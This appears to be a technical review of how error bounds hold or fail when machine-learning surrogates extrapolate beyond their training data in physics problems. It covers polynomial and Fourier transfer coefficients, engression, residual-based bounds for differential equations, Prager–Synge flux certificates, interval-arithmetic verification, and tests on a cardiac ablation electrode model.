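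Wei and colleagues tried four more network designs on the magnet and the superconductor, and none recovered the unseen phase. On the magnet, the two designs that used sine waves had errors of 4.2 and 5.3 on the table's scale. A physics-informed network, which has a training penalty for violating known physics, had an error of 1.8. For the magnet, the penalty enforced the symmetry between $m$ and $-m$ in both phases, and the network learned this symmetry but not the double well. This is a limited test of physics-informed networks, because a single well has the same symmetry and the penalty did not include a governing equation.

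The fourth design fixed the form of the free energy as a polynomial in $m$ and used small networks to predict how its coefficients change with temperature. It scored 0.12 on the magnet, better than the ordinary network. But the coefficient of $m^2$ never fell below zero outside the training data, so the predicted free energy again had no double well. Fixing the correct form in $m$ was not enough, because the networks still had to extrapolate in temperature. On the superconductor, a similar design scored 10, the worst of all the networks.

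### How the bound behaved

The researchers calculated the transfer coefficient for the polynomials and random Fourier features, using 10,000 random inputs from each region. The coefficient exceeded the measured ratio of errors in all five cases and at every training size, by a roughly constant factor. The older polynomial bounds were many orders of magnitude higher.

Wei and colleagues then moved the training region away from the transition. The coefficient grew roughly as a power of the distance, so each doubling of the distance multiplied it by about the same factor. They conclude that extrapolation gets harder in a structured way rather than catastrophically. The factor can still be very large. At long distances, the worst squared error of a polynomial of degree $d$ grows as the distance to the power $2d$. For the degree-8 polynomial fitted to the magnet, doubling the distance could eventually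 multiply this error by $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. The growth they measured was slower, and their theory does not predict its rate.

For random Fourier features, they proved that the coefficient also has an upper bound independent of distance, because cosine waves have a fixed maximum height. This bound can be very large, since the waves may nearly cancel inside the training region and reinforce one another outside it. The measured ratio for the polaron levelled off at larger distances.

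The coefficient doesn't apply directly to Gaussian processes because their class of functions is too large for it to be finite. They do give a variance, but it was too small in the unseen phase, where the squared error was about ten times the variance for the magnet and five times for the superconductor. Inside the training phase, almost every true value lay within two standard deviations of the prediction. The variance still rose where the error rose, so it could show which predictions were worst.

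A few measurements in the new phase were not a reliable substitute either. With 20 random measurements for the magnet, the estimated mean squared error was less than half the true value more often than not. The estimate remained biased low until there were several hundred measurements.

### Does the class contain the error?

The bound is guaranteed only if the error belongs to the chosen class, which Wei and colleagues identify as their main limitation. They say the true function is exactly a polynomial only for the magnet. Even for the magnet, the free-energy formula is a polynomial in $m$ but contains $1/T$ and $1/T^3$, so a polynomial in temperature can only approximate it. The bound held experimentally in all five cases, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

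Data from the training region cannot show whether the assumed class contains the true function. If we assume a cubic polynomial and $x^3$ fits the noise-free data exactly, the error bound outside the region is zero, even if the true function is the earlier alternative that differs from $x^3$ by 100 at $x = 3$.

Knowledge of the system must therefore justify the choice of function class. For the polaron, the researchers fixed the degree at 4 because the energy is symmetric in momentum and its minimum moves continuously away from zero, and 4 is the lowest even degree that allows this. For continuous phase transitions, Landau's theory justifies a low-degree polynomial near the critical point. These arguments make the class plausible, but they don't bound the error from any part of the true function that lies outside it.

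The numerical calculation adds a smaller gap. The matrix $B$ is nearly singular when some combinations of features almost vanish on the training inputs, so the researchers add a small constant to its diagonal. This increases the ratio's denominator, so the computed coefficient can only be lower than the true one.

Adcock and colleagues derive a bound that remains valid when the class does not contain the true function. They use a similar coefficient, $\Delta$, which compares the largest error outside with the root-mean-square error inside. For any $\hat f$ in the class,

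$$\lVert f - \hat f\rVert_{\text{out}} \le \Delta\,\lVert f - \hat f\rVert_{\text{in}} + \inf_{g}\Big\{\Delta\,\lVert f - g\rVert_{\text{in}} + \lVert f - g\rVert_{\text{out}}\Big\},$$

where $g$ ranges over the class. The second term measures how well the best member of the class can fit the truth in both regions at once.

In the example of $x^2$ and the constant predictor $1/3$, the linear class has $\Delta = \sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ for new inputs on $[1, 2]$. The first term alone is 1.07, well below the largest actual error of 3.67. Adding the second term gives a valid bound of about 5. But calculating that term requires the true function on $[1, 2]$, so in practice the user must assume a limit for it.

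### Derivatives no more extreme than in the data

Pfister and Bühlmann assume that a derivative of the true function is never more extreme outside the support than inside it, without choosing a class of formulas for the function. With the first derivative, this means the slope outside the support stays between the lowest and highest slopes inside it. If those are 4 and 6, the function must rise by between 8 and 12 over the first two units beyond the data. Limiting only the size of the slope to 6 would allow anything from a fall of 12 to a rise of 12.

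For a derivative of order $q$, the method extends the function from each point of the support with a Taylor expansion and uses the lowest and highest values of that derivative for the last term. Each starting point gives a range for the function at the new input, and the method keeps the tightest limits. The choice of $q$ can decide whether the true value is included. For $x^3$ with data between −2 and 2, the ranges at $x = 3$ are:

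- 8 to 20 with the first derivative, which lies between 0 and 12 in the data
- 14 to 26 with the second derivative, which lies between −12 and 12
- exactly 27, the true value, with the third derivative, which is always 6

The first two ranges miss the true value because those derivatives keep growing beyond the data. Higher orders are also harder to use in practice, and the researchers' software supports orders above the first only when the function has a single input.

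The width of the range can also measure extrapolation. Pfister and Bühlmann divide it by the standard deviation of the noise and advise caution when the result is above 1. In simulations with half the test points outside the support, they ranked the points by this score and by distance to the nearest training point. They could include about three quarters of the points ranked by score before errors rose sharply, compared with only the half inside the support when ranked by distance, because the score was also low at points outside the support where the function was still predictable.

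They also tested 80% prediction intervals on two real datasets, predicting the dry mass of a tree's leaves from the area of its crown and the age of abalone, a shellfish, from measurements such as length. They divided each dataset into eight ranges of crown area or length and left out one range at a time. Ordinary intervals, including conformal ones, covered too few cases in some of the left-out ranges. Intervals that allowed for extrapolation avoided this but were somewhat too wide. The researchers take this as evidence that their assumption held for these data, but they call it "uncheckable" when no data exist beyond the support.

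### Noise that reaches past the edge

Noise can sometimes carry information about the function beyond the data. Most regression models add noise to the output, as in $Y = g(X) + \eta$. Engression, the method of Shen and Meinshausen, uses a model where the noise enters before the function does:

$$Y = g(X + \eta).$$

Suppose $X$ is a recorded dose, and the dose a patient actually absorbs can differ from it by up to 1 unit. Even if no recorded dose exceeds 2, some patients absorb nearly 3, and their responses show how $g$ behaves near 3. If $g(x) = x^3$, responses at a recorded dose of 2 range from 1 to 27.

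Fitting only the average response would lose this information, so engression trains a neural network to reproduce the whole distribution of outputs at each input. Suppose the model is correct, $g$ is nonlinear and always increases or always decreases, and the noise is symmetric with a maximum size of $\eta_{\max}$. Then unlimited data determine $g$ as far as $\eta_{\max}$ beyond the support. More noise lets the method extrapolate further. With ordinary noise added to the output, the same assumption about $g$ does not limit how far its values can go outside the support. In simulations with training inputs up to 2 and noise mostly within 2 units, the method recovered the median almost exactly for inputs up to about 4.

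The key assumption is that noise enters through the input, and the data can only partly test it. Input noise makes the outputs more scattered where $g$ is steep. But output noise could happen to vary in the same way, and the scatter would then contain no information about $g$ beyond the data. Shen and Meinshausen analysed a case where the assumption is wrong, in which a quadratic function is observed at two input values with output noise of constant size. Engression then approaches a straight line, which is incorrect but avoids the arbitrarily large errors that ordinary regression can produce in that setting.

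They compared methods on 590 combinations of real data and training range, always testing beyond the range. Engression's squared error was more than double that of the best method in 2% of cases, compared with 11% for linear regression and 21% for an ordinary neural network. They averaged each network's performance over many training settings. For many pairs of variables, they used each variable to predict the other, and the noise assumption cannot hold exactly in both directions unless the relation is linear. The good results therefore do not depend on the assumption being exactly true. They suggest that linear regression did well because many real relations are close to linear beyond the training range.

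Engression would not suit the magnet because, as Wei and colleagues point out, a gap can separate their unseen phase from the training data, and a double well both rises and falls.

### Functions that their values on an interval determine

Adcock and colleagues study holomorphic functions, which extend smoothly to complex inputs and equal their Taylor series near every point. The values of such a function on any interval determine it wherever it remains holomorphic. This rules out, as an alternative to $x^3$, the function that equals $x^3$ on the data between −2 and 2 and $x^3 + 100(|x| - 2)^2$ outside it, because its second derivative jumps at −2 and 2.

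In principle this removes the ambiguity outside the support, but small errors inside it can still grow enormously. For training inputs on $[-1, 1]$ and a polynomial of degree $n$, the known limit on the amplification at a distance $\omega$ from zero is about

$$n\big(\omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1}\big)^n.$$

At $\omega = 1.5$ and degree 10, the amplification factor is about 150,000, so an error of one millionth could become 0.15. A lower-degree polynomial amplifies the error less but fits the function less closely.

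The function's behaviour at complex or distant inputs limits how far anyone can extrapolate it. For example, $1/(3 - x)$ is smooth on $[-1, 1]$ but infinite at $x = 3$. Polynomials fitted on $[-1, 1]$ can approximate it at inputs below 3, but not at 3 or beyond. A user who had only the data would also need to know where the function stops being holomorphic to decide how far to extrapolate.

With many inputs, extrapolation can be more stable if the function depends more and more smoothly on the later ones. Adcock and colleagues prove that the largest error over a region wider than the training data can then fall in proportion to $m^{1 - 1/p}$, apart from logarithmic factors and noise. Here $m$ is the number of examples and $p$ is between 0 and 1, where a smaller $p$ requires the influence of later inputs to fade faster. With $p = 1/2$, ten times as many examples reduce the error about tenfold.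 The result holds for any distribution of new inputs within the region, which can get wider and wider along later inputs because the function changes so little with them.

The researchers also trained a standard network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, and a neural operator on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A neural operator is a network whose input and output are whole fields, such as the state of a fluid at two times. In both tests, the error on shifted inputs fell as the training set grew, but more slowly than the error on familiar inputs.

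The theorems apply to polynomials and to networks built to imitate them, not to the networks people usually train, and the developer must choose the wider region in advance. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that holomorphy is a strong assumption that many problems do not satisfy. For some problems, however, it follows from the governing equation. For example, mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many diffusion and heat equations depend holomorphically on the equations' parameters.

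## How does a governing equation yield an error bound?

Many surrogates approximate the solution of a known equation, such as the one for heat flow or for the motion of a pendulum. The equation still applies to inputs unlike the training data, so a user can substitute any prediction into it and calculate the residual, the amount by which the prediction fails to satisfy it. This calculation doesn't require the true solution or training data near the new input. A stability constant, which limits how large the error can be for a residual of a given size, then converts the residual into an error bound.

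### Errors that grow or decay over time

Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, derived such a bound for ordinary differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. Let the true solution $x$ satisfy $x'(t) = f(t, x(t))$, where $x'$ is the rate of change, and let $\hat x$ be the prediction. Its residual is

$$R(t) = \hat x'(t) - f(t, \hat x(t)).$$

If the prediction comes from a smooth network, a computer can differentiate it and calculate $R$ at any time. Subtracting the true equation shows that the error $E = \hat x - x$ satisfies

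$$E'(t) = f(t, \hat x(t)) - f(t, x(t)) + R(t).$$

Now suppose that $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that a change in $x$ changes $f$ by at most $L$ times as much. If the residual is never larger than $\delta(t)$, the size of the error grows at a rate of at most $L|E| + \delta$. Assuming the fastest growth throughout gives

$$|E(t)| \;\le\; e^{Lt}\,|E(0)| + \int_0^t e^{L(t-s)}\,\delta(s)\,ds.$$

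The first term is the error in the starting value after it has grown until time $t$. The integral adds up the errors that the residual introduces at each moment $s$, each of which grows for the remaining time $t - s$. The formula does not involve the training data.

For example, the equation $x' = -2x$ could describe a drug that leaves the blood at a rate proportional to its concentration. Suppose a prediction starts at the exact value, 2, and its residual never exceeds 0.01 in size. The Lipschitz constant is 2, so the error bound at time $t$ is $0.01(e^{2t} - 1)/2$. The bound is 0.27 at time 2 and 110 at time 5, when the true concentration is close to zero.

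The equation allows a much better bound, because it makes errors decay. Here the error satisfies $E' = -2E + R$, and solving this gives

$$|E(t)| \;\le\; \int_0^t e^{-2(t-s)}\,0.01\,ds = 0.005\,(1 - e^{-2t}),$$

so the error never exceeds 0.005. Both bounds are valid, but the pessimistic constant makes the first one useless at time 5.

A bound based on the Lipschitz constant $L$ is pessimistic because $L$ does not depend on signs. The equation $x' = 2x$, which makes errors grow, also has $L = 2$. If $x$ starts at 0, the true solution stays at 0. The prediction $0.005(e^{2t} - 1)$ also starts at 0 and its residual is always 0.01, but it reaches 110 at time 5. A small residual can therefore accompany a large error, and any bound that uses only $L = 2$ must be large enough to cover this case.

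For a linear system $x' = Ax$, where $x$ is a list of quantities and $A$ a matrix, Hillebrecht and Unger replace the factor $e^{Lt}$ with $\beta e^{\alpha t}$, where $\alpha$ is the largest real part of the eigenvalues of $A$. It is negative if all disturbances eventually die out. They state that $\beta = 1$ is enough for any diagonalisable matrix, but this is true only if the eigenvectors are perpendicular. For example, in the system $x' = -x + 100y$, $y' = -2y$, an error of 0.01 in $y$ alone raises the error in $x$ to 0.25 before both decay, whereas the bound with $\beta = 1$ never exceeds 0.01.

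Liu, Huang and Protopapas (2023), in *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, account for this by including the condition number of the eigenvector matrix in their bound. This number is 1 if the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have equal length, and about 200 in this example. Their bounds use only the equation and the residual, so they hold even for an untrained network with random weights.

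They also give a quick bound for single linear equations in which disturbances do not grow exponentially. For $x'' + x = 0$, which describes a weight swinging without friction, a residual of at most $R$ gives an error of at most $Rt^2/2$ at time $t$ if the prediction starts correctly. With $R = 0.01$, the bound is 0.5 at $t = 10$. The error at that time cannot exceed 0.062, and the quick bound is much larger because it ignores the oscillation that keeps the error small.

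Nonlinear equations are harder because the growth of the error can depend on the solution itself. The solution of $u' = u^2$ with $u(0) = 1$ becomes infinite at time 1. A prediction that starts at 0.99 and satisfies the equation exactly is only 99 at that time, so the initial error of 0.01 grows to infinity and no finite bound can hold up to time 1.

In *Exact and approximate error bounds for physics-informed neural networks*, Chantada, Protopapas and colleagues (2024) derive an exact bound for Riccati equations, which, like this one, have a squared term. The bound holds only while the product of the elapsed time, a measure of the accumulated residual and a constant from the equation stays below 1. For other nonlinear first-order equations, they write the error as an infinite series and keep only a few terms, so the result can underestimate the error.

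When the only available Lipschitz constant is large, Hillebrecht and Unger suggest measuring the real system from time to time and restarting the calculation, so that the exponential factor has less time to grow.

### Measuring the residual of a field

A partial differential equation describes a field that varies over space and often time, such as the temperature along a rod. In a second 2022 paper with the same main title, Hillebrecht and Unger extended their bound to linear equations of this kind. The growth factor becomes $Me^{\omega t}$, where $M$ and $\omega$ come from the equation, and another term accounts for any error at the boundary.

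For a rod of length 1 with both ends held at temperature zero, the heat equation $\partial_t u = \partial_{xx} u$ has $M = 1$ and $\omega = -\pi^2$. If the prediction matches the true temperature initially and at both ends, and its root-mean-square residual never exceeds 0.01, its root-mean-square error stays below $0.01/\pi^2 \approx 0.001$.

The result depends on how we measure the size of the residual and the error. Consider the steady temperature of a rod that receives heat evenly along its length:

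$$-u''(x) = 1 \text{ on } [0, 1], \qquad u(0) = u(1) = 0.$$

The natural measure of error for this equation is the energy norm, which here is the root-mean-square slope of the error. Write $\lVert g\rVert$ for the root-mean-square value of a function $g$ on the rod, and let $\hat u$ be a prediction that is zero at both ends. Its energy error is $\lVert u' - \hat u'\rVert$, and its residual is $r = 1 + \hat u''$. The matching measure of the residual is its dual norm:

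$$\lVert r\rVert_* = \sup_{v}\; \frac{\int_0^1 r(x)\,v(x)\,dx}{\lVert v'\rVert},$$

where $v$ ranges over all functions that are zero at both ends. To see why it matches, let $E = u - \hat u$. Then $r = -E''$, and integration by parts gives $\int r v\,dx = \int E'v'\,dx$. This is at most $\lVert E'\rVert\,\lVert v'\rVert$, with equality when $v = E$. The dual norm therefore equals the energy error exactly.

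For other equations the two can differ, but within limits. As Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, explain, any well-posed linear equation has constants $c$ and $C$ for which

$$c\,\lVert r\rVert_* \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; C\,\lVert r\rVert_*.$$

The stability constant $C$ can increase sharply outside the training range. Suppose a surrogate predicts solutions of $-u'' - qu = f$ on the same interval, with $u = 0$ at both ends, for different values of $q$. This equation describes a string shaken at a steady frequency, and the string resonates at $q = \pi^2 \approx 9.87$. A prediction that is wrong by $\sin(\pi x)$ has a residual of size $(\pi^2 - q)\sin(\pi x)$. At $q = 9.86$ the residual is below 0.01 everywhere, although the error reaches 1 in the middle of the string.

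At $q = 5$, a residual of the same size and shape would mean an error of 0.002. The stability constant therefore has to be valid for each new input. If the training data covered $q$ from 0 to 5, a user who kept the constant from that range would underestimate the possible error at $q = 9.86$ by a factor of about 500.

### Why the usual training loss is the wrong measure

The usual training loss of a physics-informed network adds the mean squared residual inside the region to the mean squared error at its boundary. Qiu, Dahmen and Chen (2025) point out in *Variationally correct operator learning* that for second-order equations this loss measures the residual too strictly and the boundary error too leniently.

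The residual can be too strict a measure of error when the prediction for the rod contains a ripple. If the error is $a\sin(k\pi x)$, its energy norm is $ak\pi/\sqrt2$, while the root-mean-square residual is $ak^2\pi^2/\sqrt2$, which is $k\pi$ times as large. With 100 half-waves ($k = 100$), the residual is about 314 times the energy error.

The boundary can have the opposite effect. Suppose the predicted temperature along one edge of a plate 1 unit wide has a ripple of height 0.01 with 10,000 half-waves. The ripple fades towards the interior so that the prediction still satisfies the heat equation exactly there. The residual inside is zero and the root-mean-square boundary error is only 0.007, but the energy error is 1.25. Making the ripple lower and much finer can bring the loss towards zero while the energy error grows. *A posteriori analysis of neural network approximations of partial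 differential equations* (2025) also warns that the training loss can vanish while the true error stagnates.

The dual norm avoids both problems but is hard to compute. For the rod, finding the function $v$ that attains the supremum means solving $-v'' = r$, which is as much work as solving the original equation. For regions with complicated shapes, Ernst and colleagues make this easier by extending the residual to a simple shape that contains the region, such as a square, where fast solvers are available. This gives an upper bound on the error, and a simple shape inside the region gives a lower bound.

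Qiu and colleagues rewrite the equation so that ordinary mean squares become the right measure. Their network predicts both the solution $\hat u$ and its flux $\hat p$, which for the rod is an estimate of the slope $u'$. The loss is

$$\lVert \hat p - \hat u'\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat p' + 1\rVert^2.$$

This loss is proportional to the combined squared error in the solution and flux, up to constants of known kinds. This requires the boundary conditions to hold exactly, so the network predicts only the coefficients of precomputed fields that satisfy them.

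### Pairing a trial solution with a balanced flux

William Prager and John Synge published another way to bound the error in 1947. It needs no stability constant. For the heated rod, the user supplies a trial solution $v$ that is zero at both ends and a flux $p$ that is balanced, meaning that $-p' = 1$ everywhere. A balanced flux carries away exactly as much heat as the rod receives. The two then satisfy

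$$\lVert p - v'\rVert^2 = \lVert u' - v'\rVert^2 + \lVert p - u'\rVert^2.$$

The left side contains only known functions. The first term on the right is the squared energy error of the trial solution, and the second is the squared error of the flux. Neither can be negative, so the energy error is at most $\lVert p - v'\rVert$.

The identity follows from writing $p - v'$ as $(p - u') + (u' - v')$ and expanding the square. The cross term is twice the integral of $(p - u')(u - v)'$. Since $p$ and $u'$ both have slope −1, their difference is a constant. The integral of $(u - v)'$ is zero because $u$ and $v$ agree at both ends, so the cross term vanishes.

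Suppose a surrogate predicts $v = 0.4x(1-x)$, while the true solution is $0.5x(1-x)$, and the user takes the flux $p = 0.55 - x$. The difference $p - v'$ is $0.15 - 0.2x$, so

$$\lVert p - v'\rVert^2 = \int_0^1 (0.15 - 0.2x)^2\,dx = 0.00583,$$

and the bound is 0.076. The true energy error is $0.1/\sqrt3 = 0.058$. The bound is higher because the flux is also wrong, by 0.05. With the exact flux, $0.5 - x$, the bound would equal the true error.

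An energy error is hard to interpret directly. For this rod, the temperature error at any point is at most half the energy error, so the bound guarantees that the prediction is within 0.038 of the true temperature everywhere. The largest actual error is 0.025. In two or three dimensions, an energy bound alone does not limit the error at a single point.

The same pair of functions gives bounds on the average temperature of the rod:

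$$2\int_0^1 v\,dx - \lVert v'\rVert^2 \;\le\; \int_0^1 u\,dx \;\le\; \lVert p\rVert^2.$$

The true average, 0.0833, lies between the limits of 0.0800 and 0.0858. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) uses this kind of two-sided bound for the electrical impedance of an electrode in contact with heart tissue. There, $v$ is an electric potential with the prescribed values on the electrode and the ground, and the flux is a current that conserves charge.

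*A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* (2026) emphasises that the constant in the Prager–Synge bound is one and that every balanced flux gives a valid bound. A poor flux only makes the bound wider. But the balance must be exact, and a network that predicts a flux directly will usually violate it slightly. Dovelos solves this by writing the current as the curl of another function, which the network predicts instead. The curl of any function conserves charge, so the current is balanced even if the network's prediction is poor.

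Users can also correct the bound for an unbalanced flux $y$ by adding a penalty. For the rod, the corrected bound is

$$\lVert u' - v'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert y - v'\rVert + \frac{1}{\pi}\,\lVert 1 + y'\rVert.$$

The factor $1/\pi$ is the Friedrichs constant of the interval, which increases with the interval's length. Choosing $y = v'$ removes the first term and leaves the residual of the trial solution, 0.2, divided by $\pi$. The resulting bound is 0.064, lower than the 0.076 from the balanced flux above.

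The penalty can be much larger. Dovelos applied the corrected bound to an accurate solution of the electrode problem, using a simple averaged current. The penalty was thousands of times larger than the electric field being checked, mainly because of the electrode's sharp corners.

Trial solutions can also violate the conditions they are supposed to meet, for example by having small jumps. *A new family of a posteriori error estimates* (2025) generalizes the identity to this case by adding a term for the distance between the trial solution's slopes and those of the nearest function that has no jumps and has the right boundary values.

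### Physics penalties, residual certificates and error bounds

Training with a physics penalty does not by itself guarantee anything about the solution, because the penalty averages the residual over a finite sample of points, and the residual can be large between them.

Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tested a network that other researchers had trained to predict how a contaminant spreads through groundwater. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 at 10,000 random points, but 21.09 at a million points. If a spike occupies one hundred-thousandth of the region, 10,000 random points will miss it about 90% of the time.

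Eiras and colleagues developed ∂-CROWN, which bounds the residual over the whole region. For a given range of inputs, it bounds each unit's output between two linear functions. It carries these bounds through the layers to the network's output and derivatives, then combines them according to the equation to bound the residual. The bounds are loose over a wide range of inputs, so the method repeatedly splits the part of the region where the proven bound is furthest from the sampled residuals.

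For the groundwater network, the proven limit on the squared residual was 21.34, slightly above the largest value found by sampling. The calculation took about 28 days on a laptop. For a smaller problem, Burgers' equation in one dimension, it took about three days, while training the network took 13 minutes. The researchers expect looser limits for equations with higher derivatives and for larger networks.

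A bound on the residual does not by itself bound the error of the solution. Eiras and colleagues say that their framework gives no formal guarantee about that error, although the residual and the error were correlated in tests on Burgers' equation. Deriving an error bound from a residual bound requires a stability constant. If ∂-CROWN proved that a prediction for $x' = -2x$ had a residual of at most 0.01, the equation's decay would limit the error to 0.005. For $x' = 2x$, the same residual bound would allow an error of 110 at time 5.

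Hillebrecht and Unger also trained a second network to predict the bound. Calculating the integral in their formula took about 250 steps for one prediction at time 2, and the second network replaces these steps with one evaluation. In the simpler of their two examples, they penalised outputs below the calculated bound 1,000 times as heavily as outputs above it. They call the output an error indicator because it can still be too low. The second network is also a learned predictor, so it has the same weakness as the first outside its own training data.

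A second network can preserve the guarantee if it predicts a flux instead of the error. *Neural functional a posteriori error estimates* (Fanaskov, Rudikov and Oseledets, 2024) trains one network to predict the solution and another to predict the flux, then calculates the corrected Prager–Synge bound from both. Because the formula holds for any flux, an error in the predicted flux can loosen the bound but cannot make it false. The paper also uses the bound as a training loss for a single network that predicts both the solution and the flux.

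### Checking the calculation itself

Numerical errors can make a computed bound wrong even if the theorem behind it is correct. Hillebrecht and Unger propose estimating the Lipschitz constant from its values at sample points, and note that with too few points the estimate could be too low, which would invalidate the bound. Numerical integration and rounding introduce further errors. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also bound these errors, so that a computer can check the whole proof.

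Most of them use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards. For $x$ between 0 and 1, both $x$ and $x^2$ lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic places $x - x^2$ between −1 and 1, although the true range is 0 to 0.25. Splitting the interval in half narrows the result to −0.5 to 0.75, and further splits bring it closer to the true range. The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of inputs, since splitting each of six inputs into ten parts produces a million boxes.

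Tanaka and Yatabe (*Learn and Verify*, 2026) use interval arithmetic to prove that two functions enclose the solution of an ordinary differential equation. The true solution cannot cross the upper function if that function starts at or above the true starting value and its rate of change is always at least what the equation prescribes at the function's current value. The lower function must meet the same conditions with the inequalities reversed.

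Suppose a prediction $\hat x$ for $x' = -2x$ starts at the exact value and has a residual $R$ of magnitude at most 0.01. Then $\hat x + 0.005$ and $\hat x - 0.005$ meet these conditions. The upper function changes at the rate $-2\hat x + R$, which is at least the rate the equation gives for it, $-2\hat x - 0.01$. The method therefore recovers the sharper bound without needing a stability constant.

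For nonlinear equations the right gaps are harder to guess, so Tanaka and Yatabe train two more networks to predict them, and the user sets the maximum width. The computer then checks the conditions over the whole time interval and splits any part where the check is inconclusive. The check does not depend on how the functions were found. They tested the method on three nonlinear equations, including one whose solution becomes infinite in finite time.

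For partial differential equations, bounds often require the mean square of a residual over a region, which is usually estimated from a finite set of points. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen, 2025) bounds the error of this numerical integration and combines the result with energy estimates for the equation. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on such integrals by dividing the region into boxes and refining them where necessary.

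*Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems* (Damircheli, 2026) extends the flux approach to problems such as melting and contact, where the solution must not cross an obstacle. The bound includes the residual, the error in the starting state and any violation of the contact conditions. It limits the energy error but not the error in the position of the melting front or the edge of the contact area, which may matter most to an engineer.

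Neural operators raise a further difficulty because their inputs are whole fields. Two fields can agree at every grid point and differ in between, so a proof that uses only the grid values can miss the difference. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) addresses this by carrying upper and lower limits through the operator as functions defined at every point. The method certifies all inputs in a chosen set at once, but it needs access to the network's weights.

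Dovelos's checker needs only the predicted potential and current and a written statement of the equation, the region and the boundary conditions. It can therefore check a conventional solver, a neural network or code written by a language model. It first tests whether the two fields satisfy their conditions exactly, then calculates the Prager–Synge bound in ball arithmetic, which stores each number with a proven limit on its error. If the stated conductivity of the tissue is wrong, the checker can still certify a solution as accurate, because the bound measures error only against the stated equation.

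## How have physics-based bounds performed outside the training range?

Bounds from a governing equation remain valid outside the training range, but they widen as the predictions get worse. Only tests can show whether they are still narrow enough to be useful there. Dovelos tested several surrogates of the heart electrode and compared their certified intervals with conformal intervals for the same predictions.

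### Certified intervals for a heart electrode

Doctors can treat some irregular heartbeats by killing small areas of heart muscle with electric pulses. Dovelos models a 3 mm long metal electrode touching the muscle, with blood around it. The main quantity of interest is the impedance (voltage divided by current), which is about 94 ohms in the standard case.

The first two surrogates use a reduced basis. Dovelos solved the equation for a range of inputs, extracted a few typical patterns from the solutions, and trained a small network to predict how much of each pattern a new solution contains. One surrogate has a single input, the ratio of the blood's conductivity to the muscle's, and was trained on 17 solutions with ratios between 1.7 and 3.75. The other also takes the electrode's length and was trained on 64 solutions with lengths between 2.5 and 3.5 mm. Tests outside these ranges used ratios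 from 0.7 to 10 and lengths from 2 to 4 mm.

Both surrogates predict the electric potential and the current throughout the region. By construction, every prediction has the correct boundary values and conserves charge exactly, so the Prager–Synge bound applies without a correction term. For comparison, Dovelos calibrated 90% conformal intervals on 20 held-out cases for the first surrogate and 24 for the second, all from the training range. The table gives widths and errors as a percentage of the impedance.

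| Tests | Certified intervals containing the true value | Certified width | Actual error | Conformal intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, inside the range | 6 of 6 | up to 0.002% | up to 0.0001% | 5 of 6 |
| One input, outside | 6 of 6 | 0.8% to 15% | 0.03% to 1.3% | 0 of 6 |
| Two inputs, inside the range | 12 of 12 | up to 0.002% | up to 0.0002% | 12 of 12 |
| Two inputs, outside | 8 of 8 | 0.27% to 25% | 0.01% to 2.8% | 0 of 8 |

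In all 14 tests outside the training range, the error was at least nine times the half-width of the conformal interval. The certified intervals became at least hundreds of times wider because the checker measured each prediction separately.

A theorem guarantees that the certified intervals contain the true value, so the fact that they always did in the tests mainly confirms that the checker works. The tests are more informative about how wide the intervals are. Dovelos set a target of 1% for surrogates, and both surrogates met it in at least one test outside the training range. But the widest interval was 25%, which would span more than 20 ohms for an impedance of 94 ohms.

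For small errors, the relative width of an interval is roughly the square of the mismatch between the predicted potential and the predicted current, so the intervals can be very narrow. A 1% mismatch gives a width of about 0.01%, and a 10% mismatch gives about 1%. The predicted potential determines the lower end of the interval, which is also the surrogate's estimate of the impedance, and the predicted current determines the upper end. In the widest interval, the lower end was within 2.8% of the true value, so most of the width came from errors in the current.

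The network with one input also outputs the impedance directly. This output was wrong by 0.02% to 0.9% inside the training range and by 19% to 140% outside it, and it fell outside the certified interval in all 12 tests. The impedance calculated from the same network's potential was never wrong by more than 1.3%. Dovelos therefore recommends calculating the impedance from the certified fields.

The bounds were less useful for the size of the treated area. A doctor needs to know how deep the treatment kills tissue, which depends on where the field exceeds a lethal strength. The checker divides the tissue into small rings and tries to prove that each one is above or below that strength. For the surrogate with two inputs, it proved limits on the depth in only 6 of the 12 tests inside the training range. Outside that range, it could no longer decide which rings were above the lethal strength.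 The checker applies the error of the whole field to every ring, so its local bounds are much looser than its bound on the impedance.

### Small pointwise errors, useless bounds

Dovelos also trained a neural operator on the same 64 solutions to predict a separate value for each point of a grid. In one test inside the training range, with 1 volt across the region, its median error was 0.36 millivolts and its largest was 9 millivolts. Yet every certified interval was at least 1,000 times as wide as the impedance.

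The predictions really were that poor for this purpose, since the impedance calculated from the operator's potential was 98% to 99% too low. The grid has cells as thin as 1 nanometre to resolve the sharp corners of the electrode. If the errors on the two sides of such a cell differ by 0.1 millivolts, they create a false field of 100,000 volts per metre inside it. A field of lethal strength corresponds to only 70 volts per metre when 1 volt is applied. Energy grows with the square of the field, so these false fields made up most of the calculated energy. Training the operator to reduce the energy error, instead of the error at each point, still left intervals more than 100 times as wide as the impedance.

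Dovelos then moved the output to a mesh of 12,911 triangles that are small only near the electrode's corners. The table gives the widths for four versions of the operator.

| Version | Width inside the range (12 tests) | Width outside the range (8 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original grid | 1,000 to 3,500 times the impedance | 2,400 to 1.4 million times |
| Triangles, no retraining | 2.8% to 5.1% | 0.18 to 46 times |
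| Triangles, trained on energy error | 0.89% to 1.37% | 0.079 to 40 times |
| As above, with a larger network and four times the data | 0.57% to 0.84% | 0.089 to 42 times |

Every interval contained the true value. Inside the training range, the final version met the 1% target in all 12 tests. Outside that range, its intervals varied in width from 8.9% of the impedance to 42 times the impedance. The larger network and the extra data, which came from the training range, made almost no difference outside it.

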